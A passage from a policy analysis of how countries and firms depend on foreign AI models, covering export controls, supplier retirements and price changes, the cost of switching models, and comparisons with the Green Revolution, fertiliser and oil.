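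China also has good reasons to keep releasing open models. They bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals. They also help companies that are short of chips, because users can run the models on their own machines instead of the developer's. Webster thinks that dissidents using open models are unlikely to provoke a clampdown, since the state already watches its internet closely, but that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. If he is right, the risk to foreign users grows as the models improve, and the versions they would most want are the most likely to stay in China.

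The draft gives better terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. The spokesperson promised more help with exports for joint projects among them. This incentive is milder than anything Johnson tried, but it ties access to a country's diplomatic choices.

China's draft and the American directive would affect different customers. In June the American directive stopped people from using a model that never left Anthropic's control. China's draft would allow that kind of online use but supervise copies of models. A country that used American models through APIs and kept downloaded Chinese models as a reserve would have some protection against both measures. But the draft's exemption for online use applies only to these export controls, so a Chinese company could still close an account for other reasons.

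### Changes that companies make themselves

Anthropic restricted access based on the nationality of a customer's owners nine months before the US directive. In September 2025 it barred companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it doesn't sell its models, such as China. The rule applied wherever the company operated, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore lost access while other Singaporean firms kept it. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude's outputs to train rival models. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic accepted that loss, so customers can't rely on a supplier's interest in revenue to protect their access.

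Retiring a model affects customers in every country. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older and popular model, from ChatGPT without warning. Users complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. Business customers usually get more notice. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its API, and did so in late October. It later promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released, but the promise doesn't give former customers a right to use them. A model is harder to replace when a customer has built more around it.

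Price changes can help some users and hurt others. Google changed its prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2025, when the model moved from preview to full release. Companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The price of a million input tokens rose from 15 to 30 cents. A million output tokens had cost 60 cents without step-by-step reasoning and $3.50 with it, and Google replaced both prices with a single price of $2.50. For a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, the cost without reasoning therefore nearly tripled, from 27 to 80 cents, while the cost with reasoning fell from 85 to 80 cents.

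DeepSeek's customers had more protection when it raised prices that September, because it had published its model's weights, so other companies could run the same model and charge less. DeepSeek's output price for ordinary chat rose from $1.10 to $1.68 per million tokens, then fell to 42 cents by the end of the month, when a cheaper version came out.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, a program that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier stopped the technique behind the US directive in over 99 per cent of cases. Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that it might block harmless requests too. Anthropic passed blocked requests to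 Opus 4.8, so customers who chose Fable 5 would sometimes get answers from a weaker model. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

In August Anthropic changed the model's behaviour again. It cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent, but still barred work with possible military or criminal uses in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Biology laboratories probably welcomed the change, but they had no more control over it than over the one in July.

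Even with open-weight models, a company can set stricter licence terms for a new version. Meta let European developers use Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Its terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld the rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there. Every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so the exclusion covered them all. Europeans could still use finished products that others had built on Llama 4, and EU companies could keep running Llama 3.1 under its old licence.

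### What downloaded weights protect

None of the company decisions described above would affect weights that a user has already downloaded, though the user could still lose access to later versions. Many firms have no copy of the open models they use, because they lack the machines to run them and rely on an online service instead. If the developer removed the files from the internet, these firms might not find another company hosting the model. Downloading the weights in advance costs little more than the storage, so it is worth doing even for a firm that doesn't yet have the chips to run them.

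Running the most capable open models is much more expensive. Webster puts the hardware at millions of dollars, and the chips come from a few foreign suppliers. American policy on chips also changes often. In January 2026 the US government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China while Congress was considering limits on remote access to advanced computing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. A country that runs downloaded Chinese weights on a rented American cloud is therefore still exposed to changes in US policy.

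The owner of a downloaded model also has to maintain it. If researchers find a way to make the model leak confidential records, an API supplier can install a fix for all its customers at once. A ministry with its own copy has to notice the problem and fix it itself, and the original developer may have moved on to a newer model.

The table applies these points to the four forms of access. Some entries are inferences, partly because no customer used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as downloaded weights.

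| Event | API access | Supplier's model installed in the country | Downloaded weights | Model trained at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, June 2026 | Two models lost for nearly three weeks; older ones stayed | Probably lost too, if the supplier had to obey the order | Existing copies would keep running | No direct effect |
| US access before release | New models may arrive late or go to fewer users | Same | Present copy safe; later American versions may be late | No direct effect |
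| China's draft controls | Outside the controls | Restricted models need a licence | Published versions safe; new restricted ones need an automatic licence | Affected only if it builds on new Chinese models |
| Anthropic's ownership ban, 2025 | Lost | Depends on the contract | Existing copies would keep running | No effect |
| Retirement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 | Lost after notice | Depends on the contract | Owner decides when to stop | Owner decides when to stop |
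| Gemini price change, 2025 | Pay the new price or leave | Price may be fixed until the contract ends | No fee for each use, but chips and electricity still cost money | Same |
| New safeguards on Fable 5, 2026 | Behaviour changes at once | Changes when the supplier updates it | Stays the same, without later fixes | Owner decides |
| Llama 4 licence, 2025 | Europeans may use finished products | European firms may not build on it | Older versions keep their licence; Llama 4 excluded | Affected only if it builds on Llama 4 |
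| Limits on chips or cloud computing | Supplier may have machines elsewhere | May be hard to expand or repair | Copy survives, but may have nothing to run on | Both running it and training a successor may stop |

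## What does it cost to replace a foreign AI model?

An engineer can often switch a program to another AI model by changing one line of code. Most of the work is adapting everything that depends on the model and checking that it still works. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year, 70 per cent said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 per cent said more than a month. Only 13 per cent said it took almost no effort. These figures are a rough guide because they rely on people's recollections. Experiments help to explain where the time goes.

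### How one company replaced its model

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. Verint used the model in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for customer-service staff.

Verint first ruled out models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost, or that it could not host in every region it served. It then checked whether each remaining model could return answers in a strict format that its other software could read. Two open-weight models from OpenAI could not do this reliably. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until engineers added examples to its instructions.

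The engineers then compared each model's answers with the old model's. They used an automatic scorer, but three people first graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far they could trust it. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for jobs that involved files, so it ended up with two models to maintain instead of one. Casey and colleagues say that Verint's products have to go through this about once a year.

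Other organisations may also have to retrain fine-tuned models and teach staff what the new model tends to get wrong. They may have promised a cloud company a minimum payment, and they pay for both models while they compare them.

### Changing the model, the cloud or the chips

An organisation can replace its model and keep its cloud provider, or do the reverse.

| Change | Work to redo | What usually carries over |
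|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions, fine-tuning, tests and approval of the model | Stored data, cloud contract and staff access controls |
| Cloud | Data transfer, access controls, security review and contract | Instructions and fine-tuning, if the new cloud can run the same model |
| Chips | Software that runs the model, plus checks of speed and accuracy | Instructions and most of the application |

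The supplier manages the chips for API customers. But if a supplier offers its model only on its own machines, a customer who leaves has to replace the model and the hosting at the same time. A customer with downloaded weights can replace either one separately.

### Do old instructions work on a new model?

Developers control a model's behaviour largely through prompts, written instructions that often include examples. Tursio's software turns plain-language questions into database searches, and its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Migration* that the same prompts passed 98 per cent of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 inferred less about what the user wanted, so the researchers added rules to the prompts that the older model had inferred, and the new prompts passed every test.

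Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment at Amazon in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*. Models had to extract details such as colour and screen size from a catalogue of 128,000 products. They were scored on F1, which falls when a model gets details wrong or misses them. Having experts rewrite the old prompt raised the score on Amazon's Nova Lite from 75.1 to 76.6 per cent. It did not raise the score on the stronger Nova Premier, where the old prompt scored 77.5 per cent and the rewritten one 77.4. Venkataraman and colleagues estimate the manual work at about 60 person-days per model.

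Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, nevertheless call the loss from reusing prompts "both common and severe". They compare an old prompt with the best one for the new model, a harder standard than whether the old prompt still helps. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested the best chess-puzzle prompts from seven models on other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and sometimes did harm. An old prompt is therefore usually a good starting point, but an organisation has to test its own to know whether it is an exception.

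### Average scores can hide new mistakes

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. Yet it did reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of the questions, meaning that its success rate on each fell by at least 20 points, and reliably better on 11.3 per cent.

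GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. All three models came from OpenAI, so switching to another company's model might cause more of these changes.

### Fine-tuned models

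In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public GitHub code to see what developers changed after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Developers added a median of 6 lines to programs that used only prompts, 63 to agents (which use tools to carry out tasks), and 693 to fine-tuned applications. Lines of code are a crude measure of effort, and only 62 of the 3,931 cases involved fine-tuning, but the differences are large.

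Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works with the original ones. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to label films the way each of 19 people would, then replaced the underlying model.

| Upgrade and method | Change in accuracy from the old personalised model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, general adapter | −15.4 points |
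| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, general adapter | −12.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B to a retrained version of the same design, old adapter copied | −7.2 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, adapter retrained on the person's labels | +2.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, adapter retrained on the person's labels | +2.3 points |

In the first two upgrades, the old adapter no longer fitted because the new models had different layers. Retraining more than recovered the loss, but it required the labelled examples. Chen and colleagues also tested a case in which the labels were gone. They had the old model label the stored film descriptions and trained the new model to match, which came within 1.7 points of normal retraining. This method needs a working copy of the old model, so it would not help an API customer who had already lost access. The models tested were small ones designed for phones, and larger ones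 may behave differently.

The computing can be cheap. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining 2,000 adapters would take about 8,000 hours on a single chip. At an assumed 2 euros an hour, that would cost 16,000 euros. Finding the original examples and checking 2,000 retrained services would probably cost far more.

### Agents

An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passes back error messages and controls when it stops. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in several harnesses. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks that three of the models each completed.

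| Model | PI harness | OpenHands harness | openJiuwen harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 57% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 11% | 29% |

A company that used GPT-6 Astra in the PI harness and changed only the model to Claude Opus 5 would see its success rate halve. This is partly because PI sets no default time limit on commands, so some runs waited forever for a command to finish, whereas GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. If the company also moved to OpenHands, its success rate would fall by only about three points, but it would have to connect its tools and data to a new harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best harness depended on the model and the task, based on 52,168 runs with mostly different models.

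Kimi K3 is the open-weight model in the table that a country might keep in reserve. Even in its best harness, it completed fewer than half as many of these tasks as GPT-6 Astra. But on a broader set of computer tasks, its best score was 64 per cent, compared with 66 for GPT-6 Astra and 69 for Claude Opus 5. An organisation with ordinary work might lose little by switching to Kimi K3, but one that relied on an agent for the hardest work would lose abilities that better engineering might not restore.

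Small average differences can also matter when an agent has to obey rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often an agent kept to its rules under pressure when researchers changed the model inside it. Gemma complied 97.1 per cent of the time and GLM 93.8 per cent, so GLM broke the rules about twice as often.

### A translation office, a bank and a hospital

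Few studies have measured what organisations in these sectors spend on changing models, so the comparison below is based mostly on reasoning about who has to approve the change and the consequences of a mistake.

A translation office can replace its model most easily, because it can keep its glossaries and past translations as ordinary files and its translators already check the model's work. If the new model is worse, they spend longer on corrections, although an error they miss in a contract could be expensive. The American consumers in Nordqvist (2026), *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, often switch or cancel AI subscriptions, and a small office may behave much like them.

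A bank that uses a model to help decide on loans needs security, privacy and risk specialists to approve a new one. The bank may also have to explain why it refused an applicant. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models passages with yes-or-no questions, then removed one sentence at a time to see which sentences affected the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median agreement between two models was 0.72 for their answers but 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. A new model could therefore make the same loan decisions as the old one for different reasons, and the bank would have to check its explanations again.

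Financial regulators also worry about many banks depending on the same few AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the world's financial system, finds that banks' vulnerability depends on how critical the service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a bank could find a substitute. It also considers this dependence hard to monitor because data are limited and suppliers are not transparent. If a major supplier failed, many banks might need the same substitute and the same specialists at once, so one bank's estimate of its switching cost could be too low.

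How hard it is for a hospital to replace a model depends on the task. Changing the model that drafts appointment letters might be only slightly harder than the translation office's switch. But software that helps diagnose disease from scans is usually a regulated medical device, and its manufacturer may need new clinical evidence and approval before changing the model. The hospital can't speed this up much by hiring engineers. Device regulators also mostly assess one product at a time, so they may not notice that many hospitals depend on the same underlying model.

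Mistakes can go unnoticed in any of these places. Kim describes an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was retired, because the program hid the error. A similar fault in a diagnostic tool could harm patients before anyone noticed.

### How much more could a supplier charge?

Suppose an organisation pays 10 million euros a year for a model. A rival offers an equally good one at the same price, but changing to it would cost 12 million. If the organisation plans three years ahead and ignores discounting, the highest price increase it would accept is

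M = C / (F × T) = 12 / (10 × 3) = 40%

where C is the cost of replacing the model, F is the yearly fee and T is the number of years. At 14 million a year the current supplier would cost 42 million over three years, the same as 30 million in fees to the rival plus 12 million for the move. Above that price, leaving is cheaper.

The organisation could prepare by testing and approving a second supplier in advance. The figures below are invented, in millions of euros.

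| Part of the replacement | Unprepared | With a tested second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Tests | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Software connections | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Security and regulatory approval | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Staff training | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Cloud contracts | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **3.0** |
| **Highest price increase** | **40%** | **10%** |

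The tested second supplier limits the price to 11 million a year instead of 14 million, which saves 9 million over three years. If the preparation costs that much, the organisation only breaks even, and only if the main supplier would otherwise have raised its price by the full 40 per cent. The organisation also has to repeat some tests whenever either model changes. Preparing for only the most important uses would cost less and still give some protection if a government suddenly restricted the main supplier.

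Many companies already use more than one supplier. A chart in the opinion piece *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows that the share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68 to 81 per cent. These figures overstate how well companies are protected against losing a model, because a model used for marketing is not a tested replacement for the one that handles payments.

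The cheapest time to leave may be when the supplier retires a model, since the customer then has to redo some of the work even if it stays. If moving to the supplier's next model costs 7 million, leaving costs only 5 million more than staying, and the highest price increase the customer should accept falls to about 17 per cent. Few developers switch companies at that point. Kim found that only 8 per cent of those who named their new model had moved to a different company, while another 16 per cent had added a second one. An estimated 82 per cent of all changes came after the old model's shutdown date, when it was late to start bargaining. These were open-source projects, many of them small, and a bank would probably plan further ahead.

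### Does AI make switching cheaper?

Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that AI can now do the tedious work of switching suppliers, so customers can negotiate harder. The evidence supports this for technical work. Venkataraman and colleagues' automated system reduced the human effort of adapting a prompt from about 60 days to 2, and its prompt for Nova Lite scored 76.5 per cent, compared with 76.6 for the experts' prompt. *What a diff makes* (2025) used GPT-4o to update one program's code for an estimated $0.41 or $3.79, depending on the method. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) gave an AI system a budget of $20 per attempt to adapt an agent's harness to a smaller model. Newer models are better at coding than the ones in these experiments, so the savings may now be larger.

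However, automatic adaptation can raise running costs. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the automated text prompt improved the score by 0.6 points but more than tripled the cost per product, from 5.1 to 16.2 cents. The times Venkataraman and colleagues report also exclude outside review and launching the new system.

In the invented example, instructions and software connections cost 2.5 million euros. Cutting that by 97 per cent would reduce the highest price increase the supplier could charge from 40 to about 32 per cent. If AI also halved the cost of testing and fine-tuning, it would fall to 24 per cent. Even if all the technical work were free, approval, training and contracts would still cost 5 million euros, which would let the supplier charge about 17 per cent more.

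Developers already use these tools, and 43 per cent of the code changes in Kim's data credited an AI assistant. Most companies in VentureBeat's October survey still needed weeks, but neither source has a comparable earlier figure, so the work may well have taken longer before. Sobrado is probably right about the translation office, where most of the cost is technical. The hospital would gain much less from faster coding if it still had to wait for a regulator to approve its diagnostic software.

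## How far does the comparison between crops and AI hold?

Indian farmers could keep the wheat seed they bought in 1966, multiply it and breed from it, and no foreign supplier could take it back. Most customers of an AI company cannot keep its model, copy it or build new models from it. The comparison between seeds and models is therefore weak, but the comparison between the inputs they need is stronger. The table shows how seven differences affect what a country might learn from farming.

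| Difference | Lesson from farming | How it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One purchase of seed can supply a whole country | Weaker: copying weights is cheap, but running them takes chips and power |
| Ageing | A country needs its own breeders to keep up | Stronger: rivals overtake a leading model within months |
| Remote control | A supplier can't take back what farmers have planted | Reversed for API access, unchanged for downloaded weights |
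| Origin | Foreign breeders share their material | Weaker: private firms own most leading models |
| Confidential data | Using imported seed reveals no secrets | Reversed for API access |
| Range of uses | A bad variety or a lost supplier affects one crop | Weaker: one model can serve hospitals, banks and ministries |
| Rival suppliers | A dominant seller can charge a high fee | Weaker for now: customers have several suppliers |

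### Copying and ageing

India's single large purchase of wheat seed is a poor guide to what a country gains by downloading an AI model once. Saved wheat seed multiplies with every harvest, and model weights are even easier to copy, since each copy is exact and needs no growing season or inspection. But copying the weights doesn't add computing capacity, so a ministry that wants its model to answer twice as many questions needs more machines.

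A model also loses market share much faster than a crop variety. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the models sold on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and a year later it was about 4 per cent of its starting level. Newer models from other companies took four-fifths of the lost share. Companies typically withdrew a model after sixteen months.

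These figures overstate how quickly a bank or hospital would need a new model, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch. A model's share could also fall without its use falling, because the whole market grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. Models still on sale at the end of that year earned roughly as much as before. A leading model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. A translation office could probably keep a downloaded model for years, but a software company that did so would soon fall behind its competitors.

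Crop varieties stay in use much longer than AI models, though partly because farmers have trouble getting new ones. *An empirical examination of the dynamics of varietal turnover in Indian wheat* reports that the average turnover time rose from nine or ten years to 13 or 14 in the decade to 2010. In Madhya Pradesh, *Gender, caste, and heterogeneous farmer preferences for wheat varietal traits* found farmers growing wheats that were 30 years old on average, although experts recommend less than six years to limit the risk of rust. The study suggests that weak seed supply and farm advice may explain this. These farmers were losing yield and risking disease, but they still had a crop. An API customer whose supplier retires a model after sixteen months can't choose to keep using it.

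The rapid pace of AI development strengthens the case for domestic research teams, just as rust strengthened the case for Indian wheat breeders. It also makes free new models from abroad more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for the gap in cyber capabilities. A country that relies on open models stays that close to the best closed models only while foreign companies keep releasing open ones.

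### Remote control and confidential data

API access is more like the American grain that President Johnson released in instalments than like the seed, because the supplier can withhold it. No foreign breeder could have stopped a wheat crop from growing in Punjab. An API customer is even more exposed than India was. India had some grain in store and more at sea whenever Johnson delayed a shipment, but a customer cannot stockpile the answers it will need from a model next month.

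Imported seed also carried no information back to its supplier. Indian scientists reported trial results to the international centres, but they chose what to send, and the centres shared the results with other breeders. A government that uses a model through an API, by contrast, has to send its data outside its own network for processing. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a foreign company might expose the data or reuse it to train its models. A contract can forbid reuse, but the customer has few ways to check whether the company complies.

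Lu and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk. A government can buy a private installation of a model, or keep its records in a database it controls and let the model look up only what it needs. The database protects the records only if the model also runs in a controlled environment, because connecting a public chatbot to it would still send the secrets abroad, in smaller pieces. The comparison with farming doesn't help here, because a country could import seed without deciding which secrets to share.

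### Public breeders and private companies

Foundations and governments paid for most of the early breeding, and the breeders didn't need to make a profit from seed. The international centres kept sharing new breeding lines even after patents and national restrictions made other exchanges harder. Atlin, Cairns and Das (2017), in *Rapid breeding and varietal replacement are critical to adaptation of cropping systems*, write that small national programmes often have no other source of good foreign material.

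Private companies build nearly all the leading AI models, so Monsanto's cotton is a better guide to their pricing than Borlaug's wheat. Acemoglu (2020) stressed that Western companies had not created the Green Revolution, and he hoped AI could follow the same course. The seeds were easy to adapt because they came from outside those companies, which is also a reason to doubt that commercial AI will spread on similar terms.

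Open-weight models are a partial exception, since many of their licences let users modify and redistribute them, much as breeders could with IRRI's rice. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) find that Chinese developers hope free models will bring customers to their paid services. IRRI's job was to give its rice away, whereas a company may stop releasing weights if the strategy is unprofitable.

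Charity can also spread a private product. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership to support health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. It includes grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). A clinic could gain a great deal from this, but its credits are gone once used, whereas recipients of the seed that Rockefeller scientists gave away could grow more. The paper recommends spending some of the money on independent evaluation and on tests that work with any company's model. Such tests would still be useful if the clinic changed suppliers.

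### One model for many jobs, and several sellers

The comparison with crops understates how far a failure could spread. A failed wheat variety leaves farmers short of wheat, but a foundation model may draft letters in a ministry, check payments at a bank and write software for both, so its withdrawal could disrupt all of this work on the same day. But a model with many uses usually has many competitors, and most customers don't need the best one for every task. A national figure for "dependence on foreign AI" would hide these differences in how far a failure could spread and how easily a model could be replaced.

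Competition among AI companies has increased. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures it with the modern version of Hirschman's index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The market for running language models scored 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal companies to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, though the four largest companies still had 81 per cent. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", but the guidelines American competition authorities adopted in 2023 classify any score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

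AI customers have more choice than Indian cotton growers did when Monsanto's technology was in over 90 per cent of the crop, so a fee like Monsanto's would be harder to sustain. This choice protects customers less against governments, because a customer who switches from one American company to another is still subject to American export orders. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, but the Chinese government could restrict all of them too.

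### Is computing power the new fertiliser?

India was able to replace imported wheat seed within a few years, but it still depends on imported fertiliser and on imported gas to make its own. If AI follows the same pattern, a country will find it easier to download a model than to replace the imports it needs to run it.

The farm evidence for this argument is strong. Natural gas makes up close to 80 per cent of the cost of producing urea, and India's fertiliser plants import most of the gas they use, according to Outlook Business' *Strait to Farms*. During the 2026 war, their gas supply fell for a time to nearly 65 per cent of normal, as the government acknowledged in IANS's *15 India-bound fertiliser ships cross Hormuz safely, stocks set to rise* (2026). India also imports all its potash.

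*Iran war supply chain disruptions*, by Pal, Kumar and colleagues, uses an economic model to estimate what such a shock could cost India. In its middle scenario, the conflict lasts until June 2026. The table shows the estimated losses under different policies.

| Policy | Fall in GDP | Fall in farm household income |
|---|---|---|
| Let fertiliser prices rise with world prices | 1.07% | 11.65% |
| Hold fertiliser prices at their pre-war level | 1.15% | 4.4% |
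| Use 5% less fertiliser for the same value of crops | 0.56% | 9% |

Countries with much less industry than India have the same problem. Ethiopia has pushed its farmers to grow more wheat, but it has no fertiliser factories and spent $1 billion on imports in a single year while many farmers still went short, according to Stone's article in The Conversation. Good domestic breeding does not solve the problem either. Brazil bred soybeans for land that foreign breeders had ignored, yet Food Security Portal describes its farmers as almost fully reliant on imported fertiliser, and local prices rose by more than 35 per cent in the first two weeks of the war.

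The argument fits saved seed better than hybrid or patented seed. Argentine soybean growers and Indian cotton growers had disputes with a seed supplier that having enough fertiliser would not have settled. Similarly, an API customer could lose access to a model even if its country had plenty of chips. Downloading an open model removes that risk, but the customer then needs machines to run it.

Most countries would have to import or rent those machines. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, as *Sovereign AI* notes. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of the AI chips that public cloud companies offer. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop models, a "Compute South" that can mainly run them, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful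 capacity. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* argues that policies based only on data or software treat such infrastructure as if it were unlimited. A government in the Compute Desert can download open models but may still have to rent a foreign company's computers to run them.

However, a crop uses up its fertiliser in a season or so, while a chip keeps working after its maker stops exporting. Companies write off AI chips over five or six years, though some investors think they lose their value sooner. A country that owns its chips could therefore keep using them for some time under an embargo, though it would still need electricity and would struggle to add more. Similarly, a country with a fertiliser plant can keep running it after the engineers who built it go home. Rented computing power is more like fertiliser, because the supply can stop while the customer still needs it.

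Fertiliser is easier to replace from another country than advanced chips are. In 2026 India found several new suppliers, even though China had halted exports of urea and phosphate until August, according to RANE's *Assessing the Iran War's Impact on Global Fertilizer Supplies* (2026). A country that lost access to the most advanced chips would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

Users can also get by with less computing power, and small models could save much more than the 5 per cent that Pal and colleagues assumed for fertiliser. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that countries could train small specialised models and run them on local machines or consumer devices. Meinhardt and colleagues describe models of about a billion parameters that fit on a smartphone. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up about one gigabyte, compared with 2,800 for Kimi K3.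 A small model won't match Kimi K3 at difficult programming, but it may be good enough for routine translation or sorting letters.

So the fertiliser comparison is right about large models and rented computers, but too pessimistic about small models and chips a country already owns. Model weights are worth having in every case, although they give the most control to countries that can run them.

### The comparison with oil

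Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare AI with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East, where American and British companies signed concessions that gave them exclusive rights to land containing oil. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the large cloud companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres and models.

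The oil comparison better explains contracts for foreign-run infrastructure. Iran and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP) repeatedly clashed over profits, and the company responded with complicated royalty formulas. This steered the dispute towards the size of the payment and away from who controlled the oil. Yew and colleagues think promises about encryption and local data storage can have a similar effect. A government may win the right to keep its records within its borders while an American company still runs the cloud, can cut off the service and may have to hand over data under American law.

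Oil also shows why ownership may not be enough. When producing countries nationalised their oil industries, they still needed foreign experts, because local staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. That training is useful, but how useful depends largely on what they learned. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models is free to download, but a licence to use it in a working service starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, an organisation with 1,000 chips would pay $4.5 million a year. Indian wheat breeders, by contrast, learned methods they could use on any plant.

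The comparison between oil and AI companies is weaker on the direction of trade, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. AI companies mostly come to sell a country something it lacks, whereas oil companies came for the host country's oil. An oil producer could threaten to withhold that oil, but a country that hosts a data centre offers mainly land, power and customers, which the company can often find elsewhere. If the government seized the data centre, it would get some chips but no right to the company's next model.

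Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has likened data to a natural resource that countries should not export for others to refine and sell back. The comparison partly holds, because a country's data can improve a foreign model. But unlike a country that exports oil, a government that shares its data still has the original, though it loses secrecy and bargaining power.

Yew and colleagues base much of their account of AI on company blog posts and marketing. These sources are good evidence of how companies sell "sovereignty", but they can't show how dependent customers have become. The history of oil is probably more useful to a government negotiating over a foreign-run data centre, but the Green Revolution is more useful to one deciding whether to adapt an open model, because oil has no equivalent of seed that a buyer can keep and improve.

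### What a historical analogy can establish

The comparison with crops can suggest mechanisms to look for in AI. The record of Indian farming gives a government reason to ask who will produce the next version of a technology and where its inputs come from. McArthur (2016) found that the green revolutions needed an active public sector and several inputs at once, including farm advice, so it makes sense to check whether an AI programme that has bought chips has also hired people to run them.

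Only evidence about AI can show that a mechanism seen in the Green Revolution also operates in AI. The June 2026 shutdown proved that API users can lose a model overnight, and that proof does not depend on the history of crops.

History is not a sound basis for estimating the probability of another shutdown. *What India's green revolution teaches us about AI adoption*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the fear that AI will erode Indian skills as the Green Revolution eroded farming capacity, "but much faster". This may happen, but Punjab's falling water table can't be used to predict how quickly office workers will forget how to check a document.

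The size of an effect doesn't carry over from crops to AI either. Pal and colleagues' estimate of a 1 per cent fall in GDP depends on how much fertiliser Indian farmers use, what it costs and who pays. An estimate for a chip embargo would need to start from how many chips a country already has, what they are used for and how much of that work could move to smaller models.

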